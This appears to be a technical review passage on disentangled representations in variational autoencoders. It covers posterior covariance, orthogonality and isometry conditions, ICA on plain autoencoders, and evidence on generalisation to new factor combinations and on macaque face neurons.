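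Allen also replaced the diagonal posterior with a full-covariance one, using different data and measures. In a linear VAE, both kinds of posterior fitted the data, but only the diagonal one aligned the latent axes. The diagonal model also learned more slowly, which Allen attributes to its having only a handful of the infinitely many solutions available to the full-covariance model. On dSprites, over five runs per setting, disentanglement and the diagonality of the decoder's derivatives both broadly increased with β when the posterior was diagonal, but neither showed a clear trend when it had a full covariance matrix.

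As his analysis predicts, JᵀJ was visibly closer to diagonal than the curvature term. On CelebA with β = 4, the diagonal model had separate latents for features such as lighting and the direction of the face, while the full-covariance model separated them less clearly. Both models reconstructed the images with similar quality.

Disentanglement scores fell when Simon and colleagues used a more flexible posterior, a normalising flow, which can represent correlated, curved or otherwise non-Gaussian distributions. They report that the architecture and training procedure were otherwise identical, and they ran each model with ten random seeds. They argue that the flow should have improved disentanglement if independence is what matters, because a flexible posterior can match the prior more closely.

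| Source | Replacement | Data | Score | Diagonal posterior | Replacement posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolínek and colleagues | full covariance | dSprites | variant of MIG | 0.33 ± 0.15 | 0.12 ± 0.06 |
| Rolínek and colleagues | full covariance | linear synthetic | variant of MIG | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.71 ± 0.31 |
| Rolínek and colleagues | full covariance | nonlinear synthetic | variant of MIG | 0.73 ± 0.16 | 0.42 ± 0.24 |
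| Simon and colleagues | flow | dSprites | DCI disentanglement | 0.188 ± 0.097 | 0.098 ± 0.031 |
| Simon and colleagues | flow | 3D Shapes | DCI disentanglement | 0.535 ± 0.303 | 0.184 ± 0.039 |

If the spreads are standard deviations, the two drops in DCI disentanglement are about 2.8 and 3.6 standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The mutual information gap also fell by more than half on both datasets. The evidence is weaker for the score Kim and Mnih introduced with FactorVAE. On dSprites it fell only from 0.65 to 0.60, with a spread of 0.10 for each model.

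Simon and colleagues say that their change leaves the overall objective unchanged and isolates the effect of orthogonality. The formula for the loss is indeed the same, but a flow may alter other things:

- A more flexible posterior changes the balance between KL and reconstruction error, so the same β can lead to a different amount of information in the code or a different number of active latents.
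- A flow has more parameters, and its KL term generally has no closed form. Training then has to estimate the term from samples, which adds noise to the gradients.
- The scores need one code per image. A diagonal Gaussian supplies its mean directly, but the mean of a flow has no simple formula, so the two models' codes may not be strictly comparable.

A full covariance matrix is a cleaner replacement than a flow because the posterior stays Gaussian and the KL term keeps its closed form. Both kinds of replacement lowered disentanglement, so a side effect of flows is less likely to explain the result. A stronger test would also match the amount of information in the code and the number of active latents.

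The drop also depends on the score and the data. In the linear synthetic test, the full-covariance model still scored 0.71 on average, the same as a plain autoencoder. With only two latents, a random rotation can come close to the right axes, which may explain the large spread of 0.31.

### The objection that alignment is a bias

Stühmer and colleagues accept that the diagonal posterior makes the learned directions orthogonal, but they regard this as an error. Variational inference, which fits a model using a restricted posterior, pulls the decoder away from the one with the highest likelihood and towards one whose true posterior is easier to approximate. They describe the β-VAE as "enhancing a statistical bug" and using the bug as a feature.

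The error comes from an effect called explaining away. Suppose two independent, non-Gaussian sources change the data along (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), which are 45° apart. Because the directions overlap, either source could account for part of the same observation. If the first source contributed more, the second must have contributed less, so the true posterior is correlated. With little noise, a diagonal posterior then costs

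½ log(1/0.5) = 0.35 nats per data point,

where 0.5 is the squared area that the two directions span. The cost falls on the correct decoder. Bending the directions towards a right angle lowers it, although the model then fits the data less well.

In the earlier linear example, aligning the latent axes did not lower the likelihood, because every rotation fitted the data equally well. Stühmer and colleagues agree that the bias is harmless there and leads to a sensible solution. The bias becomes harmful when the likelihood favours directions that are not orthogonal. Increasing β makes this worse, and at β = 4 the correct decoder's penalty rises to 1.39 nats.

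This explains the bent directions and the lost source in their toy example with three sources in two dimensions. Three nonzero directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to each other, so the active directions can be perpendicular only if one is dropped.

One reply is that, with a flexible nonlinear decoder, likelihood alone cannot choose the axes, so something else must. Reizinger and colleagues argue that the gap between the variational bound and the likelihood provides a useful preference. If the Jacobian of the true decoder has orthogonal columns, that decoder incurs no penalty in the low-noise limit, while any alternative without orthogonal columns is penalised. The gap then favours the correct decoder without making the fit worse.

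If Allen is right that a larger β amounts to assuming more noise, a diagonal posterior is not the only possible cause of the lost components, because exact maximum likelihood in a linear model also drops directions whose variance is below the assumed noise. Lowering β can keep weak components, but this does not answer the complaint about bent directions, which appeared in the toy model even at β = 1.

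Both sides describe the same mechanism but disagree about the data. The bias helps when the real factors change the image in orthogonal directions, and distorts those factors when they don't, as with the three sources in the plane.

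## When the learned axes are the true factors

Some real factors do not change the image in orthogonal directions. Suppose one lamp lights an object and the wall behind it. Turning up the lamp brightens every pixel, while repainting the object a lighter shade brightens only the object's pixels. If the object and the wall are equally bright, the cosine of the angle between these two directions is the square root of the object's share of the picture, so an object that fills half the picture gives an angle of 45°. Changes in the object's brightness and the wall's brightness are orthogonal because they affect different pixels. A β-VAE would tend to learn these two brightnesses as its axes, even though the lamp and the paint are the actual causes.

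### Changing the images but not the factors

Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, suspected that β-VAEs do well on the standard test sets because the factors there happen to lie along the directions that VAEs prefer. To test this, they altered the images so that the preferred directions changed but the factors did not:

1. They trained a β-VAE several times on the original images and kept the run with the most disentangled code and the run with the most mixed code.
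2. They froze both encoders and kept feeding them the original images, so neither code changed. A further network took the true factors of each image and produced a faint pattern to add to it. They trained this network to make the altered images easier to decode from the mixed code and harder to decode from the disentangled one.
3. They added the patterns to the whole dataset and trained new models on the result.

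No pixel changed by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on 3D Shapes (pixel values normally run from 0 to 1). The control used random noise of the same maximum size. The table shows the mutual information gap, averaged over ten seeds.

| Method | dSprites: original | altered | noise | 3D Shapes: original | altered | noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
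| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On 3D Shapes, the designed patterns lowered the β-VAE's score almost to that of a plain autoencoder, which scored 0.06 on the original images, while random noise did not lower it. The evidence from dSprites is weaker. Noise alone lowered the β-VAE's score by more than a third, and FactorVAE did worse with noise than with the designed patterns. Zietlow and colleagues think the noise hides factors that change few pixels, such as orientation.

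SlowVAE and PCL both use the order of images in a sequence, but SlowVAE is a VAE and PCL is a nonlinear ICA method. On 3D Shapes, SlowVAE lost most of its score, while PCL's score hardly changed. The factors must therefore still be recoverable from the altered images, and information about time is not enough to prevent this drop in a VAE.

Such faint patterns can have this effect because the posterior's noise covers only a small region of the latent space, so the alignment depends on how neighbouring images differ. A pattern can change those differences a lot while adding little to the variance of the whole dataset.

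Retuning the models did not solve the problem. Much stronger regularisation recovered some of the lost score, but only once the models had begun to switch off necessary latents.

The altered datasets have the same independent factors as the originals, so independence cannot explain the original scores. The experiment shows that alignment between the factors and the local variance matters. It doesn't show how common that alignment is, because Zietlow and colleagues designed the patterns to make VAEs fail, and they leave open whether real-world data have it.

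### Pixel distances

Michlo, Klein and James (2022), in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*, also blame the test sets, but they look at distances between images. As Burgess and colleagues had argued, a VAE gives similar images neighbouring codes because confusing them causes little error in the reconstruction. Michlo and colleagues measure this error by the reconstruction loss between the two images, usually their squared pixel difference.

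They compared this pixel distance with the number of steps between the images' factor values. In the standard test sets, the two often rise together. For example, two objects of nearly the same size overlap more than a small one and a large one. The distances between codes in a trained β-VAE also followed the pixel distances. In Cars3D, the pixel distances put some factor values in the wrong order, which may be why models tend to score worse on it.

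The match can fail, for example, with images of a chess piece that always stands in the middle of a square. If the piece covers n pixels and we ignore the colours of the board, images of any two positions differ in 2n pixels, whether the squares are neighbours or at opposite corners. A person can easily see the row and column, but the pixel distances contain no information about which squares are close together.

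Michlo and colleagues built a dataset with constant distances of this kind, and VAEs failed to disentangle it. When the researchers changed the reconstruction loss so that distances followed the factors again, VAEs could capture the factors.

They conclude that disentanglement comes mainly from the interaction between the data and the reconstruction loss, and that the KL term only enables it. Pixel distances can explain why a latent orders positions correctly. But as they note, rotating a code leaves all its distances unchanged, so distances alone can't explain why the latent axes match the factors. The experiments with full-covariance posteriors support this, because most of the alignment disappeared even though the data and the reconstruction loss were the same.

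Orthogonality is a property of small pixel distances. If two factors change the image in orthogonal directions, the squared distances of small changes add, as in a right-angled triangle, so two small changes of length 1 give a combined squared distance of 2. The lamp and the paint change the image in directions 45° apart, so the combined squared distance is 3.41.

### Equal effects and orthogonal effects

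Several theorems state conditions under which a code must match the true factors. The strictest requires the map from factors to images to be a local isometry, meaning that a small step of a given length changes the image by the same amount from any starting point and in any direction. The columns of the map's Jacobian are then orthogonal and equal in length. If two codes both preserve distances, the conversion from one to the other does too, so it is a rigid transformation.

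Isometry doesn't determine the axes, because a rotated isometry is still an isometry. *When Is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* (Horan, Richardson and Weiss, 2021) therefore added linear ICA. As Nelson and colleagues describe it, the method first flattens the data with Hessian locally linear embedding, an older algorithm, and then uses ICA to choose the rotation. The factors have to be independent, and at most one of them can be Gaussian.

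Nelson and colleagues give an example of an isometry in which a white square of fixed size moves sideways across a black image. Each small shift turns a strip of pixels white on one side and a strip black on the other, and the strips are the same size wherever the square is. If the square's size can also vary, the map is no longer an isometry because the same shift changes a larger shape more, as with the blurred disc.

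In *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, Gresele and colleagues drop the requirement that the columns of the Jacobian have equal lengths and require only that they be orthogonal at every point. The idea comes from causal inference, where researchers commonly assume that the separate processes producing an observation do not inform or influence one another. Gresele and colleagues measure departures from orthogonality with the same penalty that Reizinger and colleagues later derived for VAEs with little noise.

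This condition excludes the codes that Darmois's construction produces. Simon and colleagues report that later work proved the factors identifiable for narrower families, such as conformal maps, which preserve angles and stretch all directions at a point equally. With three or more factors, Liouville's theorem limits conformal maps to shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform scalings, inversions (x divided by its squared length) and combinations of these. These results also assumed independent factors.

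### Dropping independence

Simon and colleagues allow the factors to be dependent, and orthogonality alone is then too weak to identify them. For example, if the data have as many dimensions as there are factors, we can use the data as the code. The decoder is then the identity map, whose columns are orthogonal, and a flexible enough latent distribution can describe any dependence between the coordinates.

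They replace independence with the requirement that every combination of factor values is possible. More precisely, each factor has a bounded range, and after stretching each factor separately, the possible values fill a cube (a square for two factors). Some combinations can be rare: altitude and temperature are correlated, but a heated room on a mountain is both high up and warm. The requirement would not hold if one factor always determined the other.

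Their illustration is a ball on a rectangular field. We can describe its position by Cartesian coordinates (x, y) or by polar coordinates (r, θ), the distance from the centre and the angle. In both systems, changing one coordinate moves the ball at right angles to changing the other:

- Cartesian: the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1).
- Polar: the directions are (cos θ, sin θ) and (−r sin θ, r cos θ), whose dot product is zero.

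Orthogonality therefore does not distinguish between the two systems. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on the field, x and y are independent, which favours the Cartesian system. The new requirement favours it even if the ball spends most of its time near one goal, because every x can occur with every y, but the largest distances from the centre occur only at the angles that point to the corners.

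Which coordinates count as the factors depends on which positions the dataset includes. On a round field, every distance from the centre occurs at every angle, but x and y can't both be at their maximum. Polar coordinates would then fit the requirement better than x and y, although the theorem doesn't strictly apply because the angle is undefined at the centre.

### The extra assumption

Orthogonal effects and a full set of combinations are still not enough for Simon and colleagues' proof. It compares two codes for the same data that both meet these conditions and, after stretching, both fill the cube:

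1. The conversion between the codes is smooth and invertible, so it takes corners of the cube to corners and edges to edges.
2. At each point u, a rotation or reflection R(u) relates the directions in which the latents of the two codes change the data. Along an edge, R can only reorder the latents or flip their signs, so it stays constant.
3. Several edges meet at each corner, one for each latent. At the corner, all derivatives of R with respect to a single latent are therefore zero.

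This does not determine what R does away from the edges, where several latents change at once. Simon and colleagues therefore assume that if all derivatives of R with respect to single latents are zero at a point, the mixed derivatives are zero there too. A rotation by the angle u₁u₂ would violate this at u = (0, 0), because the angle stays at zero when either latent changes alone but not when both change.

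They also assume that all the functions are real-analytic, meaning that their derivatives at one point determine them everywhere nearby. All of R's derivatives are zero at a corner, so R must be constant over the whole cube. The two codes can differ only in the order of the latents and in how they stretch or flip each one.

Simon and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that an effect seen only when several factors change together would belong to none of them. They treat the assumption as part of the definition of a factor rather than something to check in a dataset, which makes the theorem hard to apply to real images. The assumption restricts pairs of codes, including codes a network might learn, but their training penalty enforces only orthogonality.

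The other conditions also exclude common situations. A factor with only a few separate values, such as shape, is not a continuous latent. A real-analytic function is smooth, so it can't produce the abrupt pixel changes that occur when one object passes behind another with a sharp edge.

The lamp and paint example fails in a different way. Every lamp setting can occur with every shade of paint, but their effects are not orthogonal. We could instead describe the scene by the brightness of the object and of the wall. These have orthogonal effects, but not every combination is possible, since a lamp that lights the wall dimly can't make the object very bright. Neither description satisfies both conditions, so the theorem does not apply to either.

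### The test with 720 flows

An orthogonality penalty greatly improved the recovery of factors in Simon and colleagues' synthetic test (see the discussion of normalising flows). Each dataset had 10,000 points, each a short vector rather than an image. For the dependent factors, they typically drew 75% of the points from a complicated random distribution and 25% uniformly from the cube, so that every combination of factor values remained possible.

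Some of the functions that mixed the factors were conformal. Others combined conformal maps with changes of coordinates, such as polar or parabolic ones, that stretch different directions by different amounts but keep them orthogonal.

For six independent factors, they also report scores for VAEs:

| Model | MCC | MIG | DCI disentanglement | DCI informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
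| Flow with orthogonality penalty | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| VAE | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.97 |

All four codes contain nearly all the information about the factors, so the penalty changed how the flow distributed that information across the latents rather than how much it kept.

Training did not always find the right solution. Results were worse with nine factors, and the latent space sometimes folded over itself, leaving a code that was orthogonal locally but distorted overall. To reduce such failures, Simon and colleagues added a loss for points near the edge of the data, but this requires some knowledge of the factors' range. They also had to calculate the full Jacobian at every training step, which is too slow for images.

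The data met the theorem's main conditions by design, so the results don't show how often images meet them.

### Approximate isometry

Nelson and colleagues return to isometry but allow it to be approximate. Suppose that a small step of length s in the latent space always changes the decoder's output by at least s/(1 + L) and at most s(1 + L). With L = 0, the decoder is an isometry. They prove that, if separate runs give the same output for every input, their codes agree up to a rigid transformation, with an error of at most

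ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where c and Δ are constants that don't depend on the model.

The guarantee weakens quickly as distortion grows because of the square root. A distortion of 1% (L = 0.01) gives a bound of 0.14cΔ, and 10% gives 0.46cΔ. Applying ICA to both codes removes the rotation, leaving only the order and signs of the latents undetermined. The error after ICA is at most Kε + K′ε², where K and K′ depend on the covariance of the code and on the form of ICA.

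These two results concern only agreement between runs. To show that ICA also recovers the true factors, Nelson and colleagues need three more assumptions: the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, the real process that turns factors into data is itself nearly an isometry, and the autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly.

They tested the first result with pairs of autoencoders trained on MNIST digits from different starting weights. By changing the slope of the activation functions for negative inputs, they controlled how much the decoder could distort distances. Pairs with less distortion had more similar codes.

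They also compared pairs of larger networks trained separately on the same data, measuring the average mismatch between the codes as a fraction of the size of the latent space. For two runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the mismatch was 0.22 with reordering of the latents alone, 0.15 with the best rigid transformation and 0.20 with ICA. For two runs of ResNet-18, an image classifier, it was 0.38, 0.21 and 0.31, respectively.

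The rigid transformation uses both networks' codes for the same inputs, whereas ICA chooses each network's axes without comparing the codes. ICA achieved 25% of the possible improvement for Pythia, 40% for ResNet-18, and nearly 60% for masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of images. The networks' codes are therefore more similar in their overall arrangement than in the axes that ICA finds.

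### A plain autoencoder followed by ICA

To test whether ICA recovers true factors, Nelson and colleagues trained plain autoencoders on four image collections: 3D Shapes, MPI3D, and rendered scenes of a living room (Falcor3D) and a kitchen (Isaac3D). They varied only the weight decay, a penalty on large weights that also limits how much the decoder can stretch distances.

The first three columns below are averages over the four collections. BioAE is the autoencoder with non-negative, low-energy activity that Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues proposed.

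| Method | Modularity (InfoM) | Explicitness (InfoE) | Compactness (InfoC) | Modularity on 3D Shapes | Modularity on MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| BioAE | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Autoencoder + ICA | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

On average, the autoencoder with ICA had the highest modularity, 0.65 compared with 0.59 for the β-VAE. Most of this lead comes from 3D Shapes. The two methods tied on Falcor3D, at 0.71, and differed by only 0.04 on Isaac3D. The β-VAE's code was more compact, however, scoring 0.55 compared with 0.40. One likely reason is that the KL term switches off latents the β-VAE doesn't need. A plain autoencoder has no such term, so it can spread one factor over several latents.

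The comparison is less conclusive for two reasons. Nelson and colleagues used the true factors to select the best models, so the scores measure what each method can achieve when labels are available for tuning. They also took the scores of the three specialised methods from Hsu and colleagues instead of retraining those models. They followed the same protocol, but small differences between the rows could still come from how the models were trained.

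Even so, ICA raised the average modularity of a plain autoencoder from 0.39 to 0.65. This is strong evidence that disentanglement requires neither a KL term nor a diagonal posterior, provided that another step determines the axes.

### Real images and correlated factors

The results are less encouraging on MPI3D, where this comparison used the real photographs. ICA raised modularity only from 0.42 to 0.44, and the best method, the β-TCVAE, reached only 0.51. The factors in MPI3D are independent by construction, so correlations between them cannot explain the low scores. The photographs may depart too far from isometry or orthogonality, or the networks may not reconstruct them well enough, but these scores don't show which.

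Correlated factors would also be a problem for ICA. Its rescaling step makes the latents uncorrelated and the later rotation keeps them that way, so two correlated factors can't both be latents in the final code. If the factors have a correlation of 0.6, each latent in the closest uncorrelated pair has a correlation of 0.95 with its matching factor and 0.32 with the other. MCC would be 0.95 despite this mixing, because it averages only the correlations between matched pairs.

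Simon and colleagues avoid this limit because their flow can learn a latent distribution with dependent factors. But they tested dependent factors on synthetic vectors, and their image experiments used dSprites and 3D Shapes, where the factors are independent. None of these experiments used photographs with known, correlated factors.

Nelson and colleagues also tried ICA on a practical problem with real images whose factors are unknown. Biologists disable a gene in some cells, stain and photograph them, and look for differences from untreated cells. Technical differences, such as the laboratory, the microscope or the plate that holds the cells, also affect the images. These batch effects can hide the biological differences.

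They trained classifiers on the code from OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder trained on such images, to tell treated cells from controls. They tested each classifier on plates it had not been trained on. The score below is the probability that the classifier ranks a random treated sample above a random control, so guessing gives 0.5. The averages weight the six genes equally.

| Code | Average score | Range over the genes |
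|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 0.66–0.80 |
| Rescaled to equal variance | 0.72 | 0.69–0.81 |
| Rescaled, then ICA rotation | 0.73 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Rescaled, then random rotation | 0.70 | 0.67–0.79 |

ICA gave the best score for all six genes, although rescaling alone produced more than half of the average gain. All three rescaled codes contain the same information, so the differences between them come from the choice of axes. The classifiers were built from decision trees, which test one latent at a time, so they benefit when a single latent carries the relevant information. A linear classifier without a penalty on its weights could undo any rotation and would gain nothing from ICA.

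Nelson and colleagues then split the latents into the 25% most useful for detecting the treatment and the rest. The top quarter predicted the treatment 16% better than the rest in the original code, 33% better after rescaling and 39% better after ICA. ICA therefore concentrated the biological information in fewer latents.

They interpret this as separating biological variation from batch effects. Better performance on new plates fits that interpretation, but without a list of the true factors they can't check whether any single latent represents one biological process. Biological and batch variation may also not be fully independent, since some plates contained only controls.

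## Whether disentangled codes help with new combinations and new tasks

When Nelson and colleagues chose better axes for their code of cell images, their classifiers did somewhat better on new plates. Many researchers hope that a disentangled code, which represents each factor separately, will also work for combinations that never occurred in training, such as a blue triangle after training on red triangles and blue squares.

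### The argument for transfer

Suppose one latent encodes size (−1 for small, 1 for large) and another encodes shape (−1 for a disc, 1 for a square). We train a linear readout for size on small discs, large discs and small squares. Because the readout has two weights and a constant, these three cases determine it. It gives the size latent a weight of 1 and the shape latent a weight of 0, so it is also correct for large squares. A code with a separate latent for each combination would not transfer this way.

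Even with separate latents, a readout can fail on new combinations if the training set has too little variety. If the set contains only large discs and small squares, shape predicts size perfectly. The size readout that fits these examples with the smallest squared weights gives the size latent a weight of 0.5 and the shape latent a weight of −0.5. For a large square it outputs 0, halfway between small and large.

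The argument also assumes that the encoder gives the new combination the right code. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021), Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that identifiability theorems cover only the training distribution, so even a provably disentangled code may stop being disentangled outside it.

### Why a rotated code can work as well

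If we rotate the size and shape code by 45°, the readout for size needs weights of about 0.71 on both latents, and it still gives the right answer for large squares. If a readout computes w·s from the factors s and the code is z = Rs for a rotation R, then the weights Rw give (Rw)·(Rs) = w·s, so the predictions are the same for every input, including new combinations. The sum of the squared weights doesn't change either, so a penalty on squared weights is the same for both codes. A linear readout depends on the factors lying along consistent directions, which the neuroscientists' transfer-based measure of abstraction also tests.

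The axes matter when the learning method treats latents individually. If a rotation spreads one factor evenly over ten latents, the readout needs ten weights of 0.32 instead of one weight of 1. The sum of their absolute values rises from 1 to 3.2, so a penalty on this sum makes the rotated code harder to use. Rotated codes are also harder for decision trees to use, such as those in Nelson and colleagues' test on cell images. A neural network can learn to undo a rotation, but may need more examples.

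### Abstract visual reasoning

van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, tested whether disentangled codes reduce the number of examples a network needs. They built puzzles like Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common type of intelligence test. Each puzzle is a 3 × 3 grid of images with the last one missing, and the task is to choose the missing image from six candidates. In every row, one, two or three factors stay constant. If the first two rows each contain objects of a single colour, for example, the last row must too.

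Van Steenkiste et al. (2019) made one set of puzzles from a modified dSprites and another from 3D Shapes, and trained 360 encoders on the individual images. They used the β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and DIP-VAE, with several penalty strengths and seeds. For each encoder, they then trained ten networks to solve the puzzles from its codes, 3,600 in all.

Up to about 20,000 training steps, networks with more disentangled codes tended to be more accurate. The β-VAE score and the FactorVAE score, which mostly measure modularity, predicted accuracy best, while the mutual information gap, which measures compactness, predicted it only weakly. By 100,000 steps, none of the disentanglement scores was strongly related to accuracy. The encoder's reconstruction error mattered more, because a network with enough training can learn to use a mixed code but can't recover information that the encoder has discarded.

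Each step used 32 new puzzles, so "few samples" here means up to 640,000 puzzles, and the advantage had mostly disappeared by 3.2 million. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment on 3D Shapes with encoders trained on pairs of images that share some factors, and again found a benefit only at low sample sizes. Locatello and colleagues' large comparison had found no clear reduction in the number of examples needed for a much simpler task, predicting single factors.

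These results are correlations across encoders, which may differ in more than their axes. Rotating the codes of one encoder and retraining the puzzle solvers would isolate the effect of the axes. The experiment also measured how fast networks learn and did not test whether they can handle new combinations of factors.

### Leaving combinations out of training

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, removed some images from the training set and tested whether VAEs could reconstruct them. On dSprites, they used three kinds of gap:

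- Recombination-to-element: one combination of all five factors is missing, such as ellipses of a certain size and rotation in one corner. With each factor divided into three bins, this is one of 243 combinations.
- Recombination-to-range: a combination of only some factors is missing, whatever the values of the others. For example, there are no squares in the right half of the image, which removes a sixth of the dataset.
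- Extrapolation: a range of one factor is missing altogether. For example, there are no shapes of any kind in the right half.

They compared ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs, whose codes ranged from mixed to fairly disentangled. All of them could reconstruct the images in the recombination-to-element test, but failed the other two tests. More disentangled models did no better. When the target image had a square on the right, a model with a mixed code tended to produce a blob in the correct place, while a more disentangled model produced the most similar shape that had appeared there in training. The results on 3D Shapes were similar.

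Training on reconstruction might not be enough to make a model learn how factors combine. Montero and colleagues therefore designed a task that requires combining them. Given two images and an instruction such as "shape", the model must redraw the first image with the shape of the second. The table shows the reconstruction loss, where lower is better, and disentanglement, measured as a DCI score with a maximum of 1.

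| Test | Disentanglement | Loss on training images | Loss on left-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination-to-element | 0.96 | 36.6 | 13.7 |
| Recombination-to-range | 0.71 | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| Extrapolation | 0.82 | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

Montero and colleagues conclude that models may just be interpolating between training images if they pass only when the training set contains almost everything similar to the test images. A mixed code is enough for this kind of interpolation.

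### Decoder errors and encoder errors

A reconstruction can fail because the encoder gives the image the wrong code or because the decoder produces the wrong image from a correct code.

Montero and colleagues tested the decoder alone by training it directly on the true factors, without an encoder. Its inputs were perfectly disentangled, but it still failed to draw the combinations missing from training. The training loss doesn't determine what a flexible decoder does with those combinations. If no training image has a square on the right, a decoder that draws squares there correctly can have the same training loss as one that draws ellipses instead.

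Whether a decoder could work out the missing image depends on how the factors combine. Suppose that each factor adds its own contribution to the pixels. A missing image then follows from three others:

new shape, new place = (new shape, old place) + (old shape, new place) − (old shape, old place).

Adding and subtracting images works for the colours of a floor and a wall, which affect different pixels, but it fails for shape and position. Adding a square on the left to an ellipse on the right, then subtracting an ellipse on the left, gives an ellipse on the right and the remains of a square on the left. To draw a square on the right, the decoder must have learned that moving an object preserves its shape.

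Montero, Bowers and colleagues then examined the encoder in *Lost in Latent Space* (2022). They used the redrawing task to get highly disentangled codes, and left some combinations out of training: squares on the right in dSprites, pill shapes in half of the colours in 3D Shapes, and cylinders in part of the vertical range in MPI3D. The models usually got the position or colour of these combinations right but the shape wrong. For dSprites and 3D Shapes, the codes of the left-out combinations had shifted onto those of combinations in the training set. For MPI3D, the shift was smaller and the codes were more variable.

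The encoder errors are a more serious problem for the transfer argument. If the encoder gives a square on the right the same code as an ellipse on the right, no readout can distinguish them, however well it has learned to use the shape latent. This can happen even when the disentanglement score on the training images is high.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

Schott and colleagues tested encoders more broadly, training over 2,000 models with 17 approaches. These included the β-VAE, three methods trained on pairs of images, ordinary supervised networks and networks pretrained on large photo collections. The task was to predict an image's factors from its pixels. For the β-VAE and the three pair-based methods, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a small network to predict the factors from its code.

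The study used dSprites, 3D Shapes, MPI3D and a new set of generated faces, with about 30% of the images for training. Besides a random split, the tests covered combinations missing from training, missing values between familiar ones (interpolation) and values beyond the familiar range (extrapolation). Accuracy was lower on all three than on the random split, most clearly on MPI3D. Simulated MPI3D images gave similar results, so the real photographs did not cause the drop.

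The main exception was 3D Shapes, where many models handled missing combinations and interpolation well. Schott and colleagues suggest this is because the floor, wall and object stay in roughly the same places, so a network can read each colour from a fixed spot. In Montero and colleagues' tests, models failed when combinations involving shape were left out, but Schott and colleagues did not leave out any of these, so the two sets of results are compatible.

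When only one factor had an unfamiliar value, the models usually still predicted the others well, but their predictions for the unfamiliar factor were too close to its training average. In the dSprites extrapolation test, for example, the horizontal positions in training ran from 0 to 24, with an average of 12. A model that predicts 22 for an object at 30 places it 10 steps from the average instead of 18. Different architectures made similar errors. Giving position its own latent does not prevent this, because it doesn't determine which value the encoder should output for a position outside the training range.

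To check whether the readout was at fault, Schott and colleagues trained it on the true factors instead of learned codes. It was almost perfect on every split, with an R² above 0.99, even when some factors had flipped signs. This supports the original argument in the ideal case, but the readout had little to do except copy its inputs. Schott and colleagues did not test codes that stretch the factors nonlinearly.

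Among the β-VAE and the three pair-based methods, disentanglement and accuracy had a correlation of 0.63, but these methods generally did worse on the difficult splits than supervised networks that predicted the factors directly. The correlation is hard to interpret because Schott and colleagues calculated disentanglement on codes from both the training and test images. If an encoder misplaces the test images, that error can lower both its disentanglement score and its accuracy.

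### Later evidence on new combinations

Later studies have not settled the question. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) trained several hundred VAEs and more than 1,000 classifiers to recognise new combinations of shape and size. Linear and nonlinear classifiers generally had low accuracy, often no better than guessing. Since a linear classifier can undo a rotation, badly oriented axes alone are unlikely to explain the low accuracy.

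*Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) notes that two earlier studies found either no relationship or a negative one between disentanglement and success on new combinations. Both studies used VAEs with one number per factor, and the paper proposes using a vector for each factor instead. Such a code would still count as disentangled under the transformation-based definition, which allows a part of the code to have several dimensions.

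*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (November 2025) describes the relationship between disentanglement and compositional generalization as open to debate. It also notes that Montero and colleagues studied only unsupervised models and models that represent each object separately. Their negative results show that disentanglement is not sufficient in these models, but they don't rule out that it helps in others.

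### Single neurons in the macaque brain

If separate factors are useful, brains might represent them too. *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2021) compared the latents of β-VAEs with individual neurons. The researchers used existing recordings of 159 neurons from two macaques that had viewed 2,100 photographs of faces. The neurons were in AM, a small area of the inferotemporal cortex that responds strongly to faces. The researchers trained the β-VAEs on mirror images of nearly the same photographs.

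Their alignment score works like DCI completeness, with neurons in place of factors. A linear regression with a penalty on absolute weights predicts each neuron's responses from all the latents, and the score is high if a single latent has nearly all the weight. Several neurons can match the same latent without lowering the score.

The β-VAE had a higher alignment score than every alternative: a plain autoencoder, an ordinary VAE, PCA, ICA, two kinds of supervised classifier and a hand-built model of faces called the active appearance model. Its score was about as high as the score for similarly sized groups of real neurons when they were compared with the full set of neurons. Across 400 β-VAEs, the alignment score correlated at 0.96 with a disentanglement score that needs no labels.

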